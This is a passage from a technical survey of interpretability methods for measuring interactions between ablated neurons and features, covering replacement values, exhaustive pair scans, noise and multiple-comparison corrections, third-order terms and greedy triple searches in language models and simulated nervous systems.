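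Freezing the scale tests for the artefact. The researcher saves the value of $s$ from the intact run and reuses it in every ablated run, so that removing one component no longer rescales the others. Any interaction that disappears came from the rescaling. It is best to freeze the scale at every layer, since each layer normalises its input too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) applies the same idea to gradients by treating the scale as a constant, because ordinary gradients include the compensation and so underestimate a component's importance.

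Gong and colleagues froze the scale while searching for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling was not the main reason they became important. The average growth of the other heads fell to slightly below 0. Freezing the scale thus removed noise from the backup signal in this circuit, and the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

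Freezing the scale changes what the experiment measures. In normal use, a damaged model rescales its residual stream, which can preserve the correct answer. A researcher measuring how much damage a model can tolerate should therefore leave the scale free. Freezing is appropriate for testing whether particular components take over from others.

### False interactions from the replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) argues that an ablation can do damage by deletion, which removes information the model was using, or by spoofing, which inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the network. In the paper's example, a model has two possible inputs with different answers and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence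 is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, tries to isolate deletion. It replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task's prompts, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other input-independent replacement can do less damage, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must be spoofing. They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John and measuring damage by KL divergence.

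| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | How it can create a false interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | Removes a constant signal that later components need |
| Resample | 17.7% | Contradicts components that are still intact |
| Mean | 33.0% | May be a value that the component never takes |
| Optimal | 100% | The best constants change with the set being ablated |

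For a typical component, then, most of the damage under the three standard methods came from the replacement rather than the loss of information. The comparison covers only single components, but spoofing can also change a synergy ratio, because its effect in the joint run can differ from its effect in the single runs.

Zero ablation can make constant signals look like backups. Suppose two neurons always have activations near 2.5, and a later component works whenever their sum exceeds 2. Zeroing one leaves a sum near 2.5 and does no damage. Zeroing both leaves 0 and disables the later component, as in an OR gate. Mean ablation of one or both does no damage because the sum stays near 5. The neurons provide a constant offset and no information about the prompt, much like the 12 neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B. Whether to call them backups depends on whether the offset counts as part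 of the mechanism.

Resampling can lower the ratio. Suppose two neurons both carry the name "Mary", and a researcher resamples one of them from a sentence about Anna. The later layers then receive two conflicting names. If the researcher resamples both neurons from that sentence, both carry "Anna" and the conflict disappears, so only the single damages include damage from the conflict. Taking the two values from different sentences would leave a conflict in the joint run as well, so a report of a resampled pair should state whether both values came from the same prompt.

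Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant replacement if later layers respond linearly to the component and the loss is the squared error in the output. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. For example, an activation that is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest has a mean of 0, a value it never takes. Later layers may respond unpredictably to that value, and may respond differently when a second neuron is also set to its mean.

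Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but complicates pair tests. The constant that works best when only neuron $i$ is ablated may not be the best one when $j$ is ablated too. Refitting the constants for the pair means that the three runs no longer use the same replacements. It can only lower the joint damage relative to reusing the single-neuron constants, so it can only lower the ratio. Reusing the constants keeps the runs comparable, but the joint ablation may not be optimal. Reporting both versions would show how much refitting changes the ratio.

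Li and Janson also acknowledge that a well-chosen constant might activate a mechanism that the model wasn't using for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by maintaining many dormant mechanisms. But the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small are largely dormant on the task they tested. This is a serious objection for a study of backup, because the choice of constant could determine whether a backup becomes active.

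### A check of neuron circuits under zero and mean ablation

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared zero and mean ablation on neuron circuits in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, science questions and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, scored the neurons on each prompt, and a task's circuit consisted of the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's prompts. Li and Subramani then ablated each circuit and measured the fall in accuracy on its own task and on the other five.

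The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 for the EAP-IG circuits and 0.80 for the RelP circuits. For smaller circuits, whose neurons had to appear on at least 75% or 85% of prompts, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98. Li and Subramani also measured how much more damage ablating a circuit did than ablating a random set of neurons of the same size, and how much more it did to the circuit's own task than to other tasks. Both measures had correlations of 0.85 to 1.00 across the two ablations. Their main conclusions about neuron circuits therefore did not depend on which ablation they used.

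This seems to conflict with Yavuz's result, which depended entirely on the replacement value. How the neurons were selected probably explains much of the difference. EAP-IG and RelP multiply a gradient by the difference between a neuron's activation on the original prompt and its activation on an altered one. A neuron with nearly the same activation on both gets a score near 0, so these methods tend to exclude the constant signals that made zero ablation misleading in Yavuz's experiment.

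The correlations are reassuring for studies that ablate whole circuits, but they provide little evidence about synergy ratios. Li and Subramani did not ablate the members of a circuit separately, and they measured accuracy, which does not reflect changes in the margin until an answer flips. Individual cases can also differ greatly even when the correlation is high. With zero ablation, removing a RelP circuit from Llama-3.2-3B Instruct did on average 0.49 more damage than removing a random set, as a share of the model's original accuracy. With mean ablation, the difference was only 0.36.

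A synergy ratio is more sensitive to the choice of replacement value than the damages themselves are, because it depends on the small gap between the joint damage and the sum of the single damages. Suppose zero ablation gives single damages of 0.30 each and a joint damage of 0.63, while mean ablation gives 0.33 each and 0.60. No damage changes by more than 10%, but the ratio falls from 1.05 to 0.91 and the interaction term changes sign.

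## How to run an exhaustive pair scan

An exhaustive pair scan ablates every pair from a chosen set of neurons and computes the interaction term for each. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the neurons and telling real interactions from noise, since the ablations are simple.

### The procedure

Let $m_x(S)$ be the logit difference on prompt $x$ when the set $S$ is ablated, and $m_x(\varnothing)$ the logit difference of the intact model.

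1. Fix the behaviour, the prompts, the replacement value and the output measure. Decide how large an interaction has to be to matter. Divide the prompts into three groups, for selection, scanning and confirmation.
2. Choose $n$ candidate neurons using only the selection prompts, then freeze the list.
3. On every scanning prompt, run the intact model, each single ablation and each pair ablation.
4. Compute the interaction separately for each prompt and pair, and keep these values as well as their average: $I_x(i,j) = m_x(i) + m_x(j) - m_x(i,j) - m_x(\varnothing)$
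5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for random control pairs.
6. Measure the pairs that stand out again on the confirmation prompts.

The formula in step 4 is the interaction term written in logit differences instead of damages. Because all four runs use the same prompt, differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. Yavuz also includes an unmodified run in every batch and measures each effect relative to it, which guards against small numerical differences between batches.

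The control pairs need to resemble the candidates. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of a simulated walking circuit based on the wiring of a real nervous system, tested 24 random pairs from elsewhere in the network and found interactions of exactly 0, because removing inert neurons changes nothing. Almost any interaction would look special next to such controls. Yavuz matched his random neurons to the candidates by layer, but a stricter control would also match them by the damage each neuron causes when ablated alone. If the candidates are the strongest neurons in the model, no exact match exists, but the next-strongest neurons are a reasonable substitute if each interaction is divided by the sum of the pair's individual damages.

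For step 6, *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) offers a demanding check, which it applies to groups of attention heads. It uses the number of heads ablated in each group to predict the damage, adds one interaction at a time to the predictive model, and tests the predictions on held-out data. An interaction that improves those predictions is unlikely to be an accident of the original prompts.

### How many pairs there are

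A set of $n$ neurons contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The times below assume 100 prompts and a computer that completes 1,000 runs per second.

| Candidates | Neurons | Pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small selected group | 12 | 66 | 8 seconds |
| A larger selected group | 100 | 4,950 | 8 minutes |
| One layer of GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 5.5 days |
| All neurons in GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 679 million | 2.2 years |

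The table counts each neuron once. Treating a neuron at 15 token positions as 15 separate units would multiply the number of pairs by about 225. Yavuz avoids this by ablating only at the last token of the prompt. With 12 neurons, he can measure all 4,096 subsets, including the 66 pairs.

Even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has too many neuron pairs to test them all in practice. An "exhaustive" scan therefore tests every pair within a preselected set of neurons, and the result depends on how the researcher selected that set.

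### What the selection leaves out

Most researchers select neurons by their single effects, which excludes dormant backups. Suppose a circuit has 11 neurons that each add 0.3 to the logit difference, and a twelfth, A, that adds 1 but has a partial backup, B. Ablating A lowers the logit difference by only 0.3 because B restores 0.7, and ablating B alone has no effect. The 12 neurons with the largest single effects are therefore A and the 11 others. All 66 pairs among them are additive, so the scan misses B, the backup for the circuit's most important neuron.

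Choosing neurons by their single-ablation effects also favours dependent neurons, because ablating any one member of an AND gate causes the full damage. So if a scan finds that effects are additive among the strongest neurons, this is better evidence against dependence than against backup.

Yavuz tries to reduce the problem by taking the six neurons with the largest measured effects and six more chosen by a gradient estimate. This helps with neurons whose measured effects are weak, but Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can also have a gradient of 0.

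*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) suggests how much a ranking by single ablations can miss. It studies features from cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that stand in for a model's MLPs and whose features can write to several later layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, about 4,188 feature occurrences were active on an average prompt, but only about 255 had any effect when ablated alone. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the researchers built circuits from the 800 highest-ranked occurrences. Ranking by gradients gave a circuit with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.22, compared with 1.13 when ranking by single ablations. Most of the 800 occurrences in the better circuit must have had no measurable effect alone.

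They attribute the missing effects to redundancy and compensation. But the same pattern could arise if many features had additive effects too small to detect with a single ablation.

One remedy is to ablate the strongest neuron, or the whole group of candidates, and then measure how much additional damage ablating each remaining neuron does. Neurons that do much more damage than they did alone should be added to the candidates. For GPT-2 small, this takes about 36,864 extra runs per prompt, instead of the 679 million needed to test every pair. Adding some randomly chosen neurons to the candidates would also help show whether the selected ones are typical.

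### Noise, intervals and multiple comparisons

An interaction is a small difference between large numbers, so rounding matters. Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. For values between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. The interaction on one prompt combines four logit differences, or eight logits, and rounding eight logits in this range adds a total error of up to 0.5.

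To estimate this noise, Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets per question with a different batch size. The largest discrepancy was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. He counted an interaction only if it exceeded both three times the largest discrepancy and 5% of the whole group's effect. In the noisiest model, an interaction therefore had to exceed 1.5 logits to count. The simplest solution is to run the scan in 32-bit precision, as Yavuz did with his smallest model. If there isn't enough memory for that, averaging over prompts reduces the error, provided that the rounding errors don't all go in the same direction.

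Variation between prompts is a separate source of uncertainty, which a bootstrap can estimate. The researcher resamples the prompts with replacement and recomputes the average interaction. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form a 95% interval. All the runs for a prompt have to stay together. Prompts that share a fact or a template should stay together too, since treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. The synergy ratio is better computed by averaging the damages before dividing, because the summed damage on a single prompt can be close to 0.

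In a study of GPT-2 small's early MLP layers, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) follows good practice by reporting each pair's interaction under both mean and resample ablation, with a 95% interval over 1,000 prompt pairs.

In a large scan, some pairs will look unusual by chance. If no pair interacts and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, a scan of 66 pairs gives about 3 false positives and a scan of 4,950 gives about 248. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, so each of 4,950 pairs would need a p-value below about 0.00001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs it flags. Another option is to record the largest standardised error among all pairs in each bootstrap sample and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. This accounts for the correlation between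 pairs that share a neuron.

The largest measured interactions are the largest partly because noise inflated them, and a correction does not remove this exaggeration. The confirmation prompts give a fairer estimate of their size.

The average can also hide interactions that cancel. Suppose two neurons back each other up when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, with an interaction of 0.4, but depend on each other when it is the second, with an interaction of −0.4. If the two orders are equally common, the average is 0 and the pair looks additive. Splitting the prompts by name order would reveal this, but only if the researcher thinks to do it. Averaging the absolute value of the interaction is a more general check. This average is above 0 even for pure noise, so the researcher has to compare it with the noise floor. If a prompt's interaction is similar when the same question is rephrased,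 it is probably real.

### What a claim of additivity requires

Failing to find an interaction does not show that a pair is additive, because the scan may be too noisy to detect one. To claim additivity, a researcher needs to set an equivalence margin, the largest interaction too small to matter, and show that the confidence interval for the interaction lies entirely within that margin. A 90% interval within the margin corresponds to passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large positive interaction and one against a large negative one.

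In the examples below, the single damages sum to 0.60 and the margin is 10% of that sum, or 0.06 in either direction.

| 90% interval for the interaction | Includes 0 | Inside the margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.03 | Yes | Yes | Additive within the margin |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | No | Yes | A real interaction, but too small to matter |
| −0.10 to 0.15 | Yes | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | No | No | Superadditive |

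An ordinary significance test would give the same result for the first and third pairs, even though the third pair's interaction could be a quarter of the summed damages.

Yavuz flags interactions larger than 5% of the group's effect, but a pair below this threshold is not necessarily additive. In an additive group of 12 equal neurons, each neuron accounts for 8.3% of the group's effect, so a pair could have a synergy ratio anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 without exceeding the threshold. His additive fit to all 4,096 subsets is a stronger test, because small interactions in the same direction accumulate in large subsets.

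This accumulation also affects the choice of margin. If $k$ neurons have equal single damages, every pair has the same ratio $R$, and there are no interactions among three or more, the ratio for the whole group is

$R_k = 1 + (k-1)(R-1)$

With 12 neurons and a pair ratio of 1.1, the group's ratio is 2.1, so interactions that seem negligible in each pair can more than double the damage from the group. To keep the group's ratio within 10% of 1, the pair ratios would have to be within about 0.9% of 1. A claim about the group therefore requires either a very narrow margin for the pairs or a direct measurement of the group.

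If the margin is a share of the damage from ablating each neuron alone, it becomes too small to be useful when that damage is near 0, as it is for backup neurons. A fixed share of the intact model's logit difference works better in those cases. A scan supports the claim that every pair is additive only if every pair's interval lies inside the margin, and this claim needs no further correction for multiple comparisons. A claim about only the pairs that pass does need a correction, because some of them may have passed by luck.

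### Screening pairs with second derivatives

When there are too many pairs to ablate, derivatives can suggest which ones to test. Consider two neurons in the same layer, with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ that ablation would change to $h_i'$ and $h_j'$. Neither activation depends on the other, so if everything else entering the layer stays the same, the logit difference is a function of the two. Its values in the four runs are the corners of a rectangle, and calculus gives the interaction exactly:

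$I_x(i,j) = -\displaystyle\int_{h_i'}^{h_i}\int_{h_j'}^{h_j} \dfrac{\partial^2 m_x}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,dt\,ds$

where $s$ and $t$ are the activations of $i$ and $j$ as they vary between the corners. The mixed second derivative measures how much the effect of changing one activation depends on the other. If it is roughly constant across the rectangle, its value in the intact model is enough:

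$I_x(i,j) \approx -(h_i - h_i')(h_j - h_j')\,\dfrac{\partial^2 m_x}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}$

For zero ablation, the two differences are $h_i$ and $h_j$. If $i$ is in an earlier layer than $j$, ablating $i$ also changes $h_j$, so the approximation needs an extra term.

Automatic differentiation can compute one neuron's mixed derivatives with all the others in one extra pass, which takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary run. Scanning one layer of GPT-2 small then takes 3,072 such passes per prompt instead of 4.7 million pair ablations.

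The method is limited because it uses only one corner of the rectangle, the intact state. Near that state, the output is flat in the OR circuit described earlier and linear in the AND circuit. The mixed derivative is 0 in both cases, so the method predicts no interaction, but the true interactions are 1 for OR and −1 for AND. The errors are less extreme for smooth functions. For two neurons that each add 1.5 to a margin of 3, the method predicts an interaction of 0.09 in the probability of "Mary", half the true value of 0.18.

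A more accurate screen ablates $i$ and compares the gradient estimates for all the other neurons before and after. This approximates only the second ablation. Whichever screen researchers use, they can estimate how many interactions it misses by ablating a random sample of the pairs it rejects.

### Pair scores in Hedonic Neurons and FAP-Synergy

Chowdhury and colleagues use second derivatives to group neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They had fine-tuned the models to score how well documents match search queries, using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable updates to frozen weights. Their ablation removes a neuron's update and leaves its original weights in place. Pairwise Ablation Synergy, their score for a pair, is the average over inputs of

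$\ell(x) - \ell_{-i}(x) - \ell_{-j}(x) + \ell_{-ij}(x)$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for the document and the subscripts show which neurons they ablated. They estimate it from the mixed second derivative multiplied by the changes in the two activations.

This is the interaction term with its sign reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues included a minus sign in their 2025 preprint and removed it in the version published at ICLR 2026, but they still describe a positive score as a more-than-additive effect of joint ablation.

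An algorithm from game theory then groups each neuron with the partners it scores highest with. Ablating one of these groups lowered ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 to 0.17 on new queries. Ablating groups formed by clustering similar activations lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.04. The pair scores evidently identify important neurons, but this doesn't show that the neurons interact. Multiplying by the changes in activation favours the neurons that fine-tuning altered most, and ablating those would lower ranking quality more even if their effects were additive.

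More fundamentally, the formula as written should give every pair a score of 0. Chowdhury and colleagues read $\ell$ from the residual stream immediately after the layer under study, with a fixed linear map. The MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so the effects of two neurons in the same layer on $\ell$ are exactly additive. Since the scores they report are not 0, their code presumably includes a nonlinear step that the formula omits. They acknowledge that the method ignores attention and interactions among three or more neurons.

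Chen, He and Mesgarani use real interventions instead of second derivatives, but only for features near the cutoff of a gradient ranking. Their method, FAP-Synergy, tests each borderline feature with eight partners sampled from the features already in the circuit. For each pair, it subtracts the two separate gains in the output measure from the joint gain. If the median result is positive, the feature moves up in the ranking.

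On sentences like the one about Mary and John, this reduced the KL divergence between circuits of 50 feature occurrences and the original model from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. The plain gradient ranking achieved about the same divergence with 75 occurrences. With 100 occurrences the improvement was only 0.01 in each model, and with 200 there was none. Ranking by single ablations did about as well as FAP-Synergy for the 50-occurrence circuit in Gemma, with a divergence of 0.81, although it required more than 4,000 runs per prompt. Some of the improvement over gradients may therefore come from using real interventions rather than from taking interactions into account.

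FAP-Synergy does not solve the problem of dormant backups. Its scores measure gains from features that are present, so an AND pair scores above 0 and an OR pair scores below 0. Because the method ignores negative scores, it can promote a feature that depends on others in the circuit, but not one that backs them up.

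## Three-way interactions and the greedy search for triples

A pair scan misses a mechanism if three components can each do the same job. Ablating any two leaves the third in place, so every single and pair ablation looks harmless. Finding such a mechanism requires triple ablations, but even a modest list of candidates contains so many triples that researchers usually test only a few.

### The third-order term

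The third-order interaction is the part of a triple's joint damage that its single damages and pair interactions do not account for:

$I(i,j,k) = D(i,j,k) - D(i,j) - D(i,k) - D(j,k) + D(i) + D(j) + D(k)$

The single damages come back with a plus sign because the three pair damages include each of them twice, so subtracting the pairs removes each one once too often. This is an example of inclusion and exclusion, and the same pattern works for a set $S$ of any size:

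$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} D(T)$

Here $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$, and the damage from ablating nothing is 0. The formula is the Möbius transform of $D$. It loses no information, since adding up the terms for all the subsets of $S$ gives back $D(S)$.

Suppose neurons A, B and C have single damages of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The pair damages are 1.0 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C, and the joint damage from all three is 1.5. Only A and B interact as a pair, with an interaction of 0.3. The third-order term is the joint damage minus the sum of the pair damages plus the sum of the single damages, or 1.5 − 2.3 + 1.0 = 0.2. The joint damage of 1.5 consists of 1.0 from the single damages, 0.3 from the pair interaction and 0.2 from the three-way interaction.

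The synergy ratio for a triple is its joint damage divided by the sum of its three single damages, which is 1.5 in this example. It combines the pair interactions with the third-order term:

$R(i,j,k) = 1 + \dfrac{I(i,j) + I(i,k) + I(j,k) + I(i,j,k)}{D(i) + D(j) + D(k)}$

The next table keeps the single and pair damages from the example and varies only the joint damage.

| Joint damage | Third-order term | Ratio |
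|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the ratio is above 1 entirely because A and B interact, and C plays no part in the interaction. In the last row, the pair interaction and the third-order term cancel, so the triple looks additive. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence of a three-way mechanism unless the report also gives the pair interactions.

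The sign of the third-order term is also harder to interpret than the sign of a pair interaction. The table below extends the toy circuits to three neurons and adds a circuit that works when at least two of its neurons are active.

| Circuit | Each single | Each pair | All three | Each pair interaction | Third-order term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
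| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Any two of three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | undefined |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The OR and AND circuits are opposites, but both have a third-order term of 1. The two-of-three circuit still works after losing any one neuron, yet its term is negative. A researcher therefore has to interpret the third-order term together with the pair interactions. The third-order term is also noisier than the pair interactions because it combines eight runs instead of four. With the bfloat16 rounding described earlier, the worst-case error on one prompt doubles from 0.5 to 1 logit.

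The simulated fly circuit in *ApproxBrain* has the AND pattern. Its average loss of walking performance is 0.017 with all three interneurons present and 0.912 after removing any one, any two or all three. Starting from the intact circuit, the damage from each of these removals is therefore 0.895, which gives pair interactions of −0.895 and a third-order term of +0.895. *ApproxBrain* reports a single dominant pair interaction of −0.89 and a third-order term of only 0.058. Presumably it measured them from a different starting point, such as a network with many more neurons present.

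### Interactions averaged over inputs

The Möbius terms describe departures from one baseline, the intact model. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose a different decomposition in a blog post, *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, based on the mathematics in their paper *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023). Their baseline is the average output over an input distribution that the researcher chooses. The interaction of two components is what remains of the output after subtracting this average and what each component's value predicts alone.

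If $f$ is the output and the two components have values $x_0$ and $y_0$ on the prompt being studied, the interaction is

$f(x_0,y_0) - \mathbb{E}_Y f(x_0,Y) - \mathbb{E}_X f(X,y_0) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f(X,Y) - \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)} f(X,Y)$

where $\mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y$ draws the two values from separate prompts and $\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}$ draws both from the same prompt.

The choice of baseline can change which terms seem to matter. Suppose the output is the product $xy$, and both values are 1 on the current prompt. Zeroing either value, or both, causes a damage of 1, so the pair interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Now suppose that across prompts each value is equally often 1 and −1, independently of the other. The average output is then 0, even when one of the values is known. The averaged decomposition therefore assigns nothing to the single components and the whole output of 1 to their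 interaction. The results differ because zero ablation measures what the model would lose without each component, while the averaged decomposition shows which values one has to know to predict the output.

The two initialisms in the post's title stand for two versions of the method. The generalized Wick product decomposition (GWPD) explains the output on a particular input, as above. Its interaction terms always average to 0 over the chosen distribution, so averaging them over those prompts says nothing about the model. The generalized cumulant product decomposition (GCPD) explains the average output instead. For two components, its interaction is

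$K_f(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)} f - \mathbb{E}_X\mathbb{E}_Y f$

This measures the average effect of taking the two values from the same prompt rather than from separate prompts. If $f$ is a product, it is the ordinary covariance. With three components, the researcher needs five averages, one for each way of grouping the components by the prompt that supplies their values. The third-order term is the average with all three values from one prompt, minus the three averages in which only two share a prompt, plus twice the average with three separate prompts.

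### The greedy search and its cost

A greedy triple search starts with the highest-scoring pair from a pair scan. It then tries each remaining component as the third member and keeps the one that raises the score most. The times below assume 100 prompts and 1,000 runs per second, as the pair scan times do.

| Candidates | All triples | Time for all triples | Triples the greedy search tests | Time after the pair scan |
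|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 220 | 22 seconds | 10 | 1 second |
| 100 | 161,700 | 4.5 hours | 98 | 10 seconds |
| 3,072 | 4.8 billion | 15 years | 3,070 | 5 minutes |

A greedy search is unnecessary for 12 neurons, and Yavuz's ablations of every subset of the 12 include all 220 triples. For 100 neurons, testing every triple is slow but possible. The greedy search becomes necessary when there are about as many neurons as in one layer of GPT-2 small.

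The triple that a greedy search finds depends on the score it maximises. Suppose neurons P, Q and R do additive damage of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. Neurons C, D and E do only 0.1 each, but C and D together do 1.0. C and E together do 0.3, as do D and E, and all three do 1.5. A greedy search for the most damage picks P and Q and then R, with a joint damage of 2.5 and a ratio of 1. A search for the largest interaction picks C and D and then E, with a joint damage of 1.5 and a ratio of 5. The first triple suits someone who wants to disable the behaviour, and the second suits someone looking for backups. Maximising the ratio is riskier because it favours neurons whose single damages are close to 0 and mostly noise.

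### When greedy search fails

In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that greedy search is nearly optimal for a large class of problems. Applied to ablation, their theorem has two conditions. Damage must be monotone, so that ablating more components never reduces it. It must also be submodular, which means that the conditional damage from a component never grows as more of the others go missing. Under these conditions, a search that starts from nothing and adds the most damaging component at each step finds a set of $k$ components with at least

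$1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{1}{k}\right)^k$

of the largest possible damage. This share is 70% for triples and approaches 63% for large sets. Starting from the best pair raises the guarantee for triples to 78%, because under submodularity the best pair does at least two thirds of the best triple's damage and the third step closes at least a third of the remaining gap.

Submodularity implies that the interaction between a pair is never positive, so a single superadditive pair violates it. The guarantee for greedy search therefore fails in exactly the cases where components back one another up. The guarantee also applies only when the search maximises the damage itself, not the interaction or the ratio.

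A greedy search can perform very badly when three neurons form an OR circuit. Suppose ablating all three does 3 logits of damage, but ablating any one or two of them does none. The other nine of the 12 candidates have additive damages of 0.1 logits each. A greedy search for damage picks three of those nine and reaches 0.3 logits, a tenth of the true maximum. This share approaches 0 as the nine small damages shrink. A greedy search for interactions does no better, because all 66 pairs have an interaction of 0. Noise then determines the first pair, and only three of the 66 pairs lie inside the OR circuit.

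Redundancy can involve far more than three parts. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of identifying the language of a long French sentence, where replacing any one word with an English word changes almost nothing. Even an exhaustive search of triples would miss this kind of redundancy. Conditional co-ablation, discussed with attention heads below, tests for redundancy among larger sets of components by removing a whole group first.

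Greedy search can work well in the opposite direction. Backward elimination starts with all the components and repeatedly discards the one whose removal affects the behaviour least, to find a small set sufficient for that behaviour. In *ApproxBrain*, this method found the smallest sufficient set in all 21 test runs on artificial systems of 10 neurons, including systems with redundant pairs. But such sets leave out backups, just as a faithful circuit can leave out one sender of each OR gate.

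Choosing and measuring a triple on the same prompts inflates its score, as it does for pairs, and a greedy search adds to the inflation at each step. Suppose 12 neurons are perfectly additive, with damages of 0.2 each, and each interaction term has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of the 66 pair interactions will appear to be about 0.12. The best of the 10 possible third neurons will then add another 0.13 or so, because choosing it selects for positive errors in three more terms. The triple's ratio will appear to be about 1.4 instead of its true value of 1. Researchers can remove this inflation by remeasuring both the triple and the single damages on confirmation prompts. For the same reason, *ApproxBrain* uses separate simulations to test the sets that its searches find.

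### Essential triples in a simulated worm

Triples whose members seem unimportant alone and in pairs occur in a realistic wiring diagram. Towlson and Barabási (2019), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, used the mapped connections of a small worm to simulate every ablation of one, two or three of its 279 neurons outside the throat. They calculated how many of the worm's 95 body muscles could move independently in response to signals from its touch neurons. For the intact worm, the number was 89. They called a neuron, pair or triple essential if removing it lowered this number.

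Twenty neurons were essential on their own. Apart from the trivial case of removing both touch neurons for the rear of the body, 57 of the 38,781 pairs were essential even though neither neuron was essential on its own. Of the 3,580,779 triples, 46 were essential even though they contained no essential neuron or essential pair.

The largest group of triples with a simple mechanism comes from six neurons that provide the only connections to four muscles. Removing two of them leaves four separate signals, enough to control each muscle independently, but removing a third leaves only three. Any three of the six therefore form an essential triple, which accounts for 20 of the 46 triples. Four neurons that serve two muscles account for another 4, and three neurons that are the only connections to one muscle account for 1. The remaining 21 triples have more varied mechanisms further from the muscles.

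A greedy search for loss of control could not find any of the 46 triples. It would start from a pair that already reduces control and always keep that pair, but none of the 46 contains such a pair. These triples are also so rare that a random sample of 10,000 triples would probably include none.

These predictions come from a simplified linear model, and they concern whether independent control is possible, not how the worm actually moves. The model can't represent partial losses, and removing a neuron in it can never improve control. But Towlson and Barabási also describe an earlier experiment on real worms with an even higher-order effect. When researchers ablated four classes of sensory neurons together, larvae in any environment entered a dormant stage that normally helps them survive harsh conditions. Ablating smaller subsets did not have this effect.

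### Triple ablations in Geneformer

Kendiukhov ran all seven ablations on each of eight triples in Geneformer, the 18-layer single-cell model trained on about 100 million cells with genes as tokens. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, each of which represents one layer's activations with 4,608 features, only 32 of them active at a time. Every triple had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven triples, all three features came from the same biological process (vesicle transport in three, cell division in two and metabolism in two). The eighth combined DNA damage with cell division.

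For each ablation, Kendiukhov measured the change in layer-17 features across 200 cells from a leukaemia cell line as Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by a standard deviation. He computed his version of the synergy ratio from the sizes of these values. The average ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Among 5,000 cases in which at least one ablation significantly affected a layer-17 feature, 4,703 were subadditive, 290 were additive and 7 were superadditive. After two features had been ablated, ablating the third usually had little further effect, and the median further effect ranged from 0.006 to 0.184 across the triples.

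Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are involved, with each feature carrying much the same information. The fall in the ratio from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triples does not support the claim that redundancy deepens. If three features have equal effects, pair ratios of 0.74 and no third-order interaction, the earlier formula for groups predicts a triple ratio of 0.48. The measured ratio is higher, so the third-order term is positive and partly offsets the pair interactions.

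A more basic problem is that Cohen's $d$ may not add even when the changes themselves do. Suppose $k$ ablations each change a feature by an average of $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across cells, and the changes add exactly and vary independently. The joint change has an average of $k\mu$ but a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma$, so if $d$ divides by the standard deviation of the change, the ratio is

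$R = \dfrac{k\mu / (\sqrt{k}\,\sigma)}{k\mu/\sigma} = \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$

The expected ratios are 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triples, close to the measured 0.74 and 0.59, so perfectly additive features could have produced nearly the same averages. If the changes rise and fall together across cells, the expected ratios are even lower. The measure could also hide backups, since a pair whose joint change is 30% above the sum of the individual changes would have a ratio of about 0.92.

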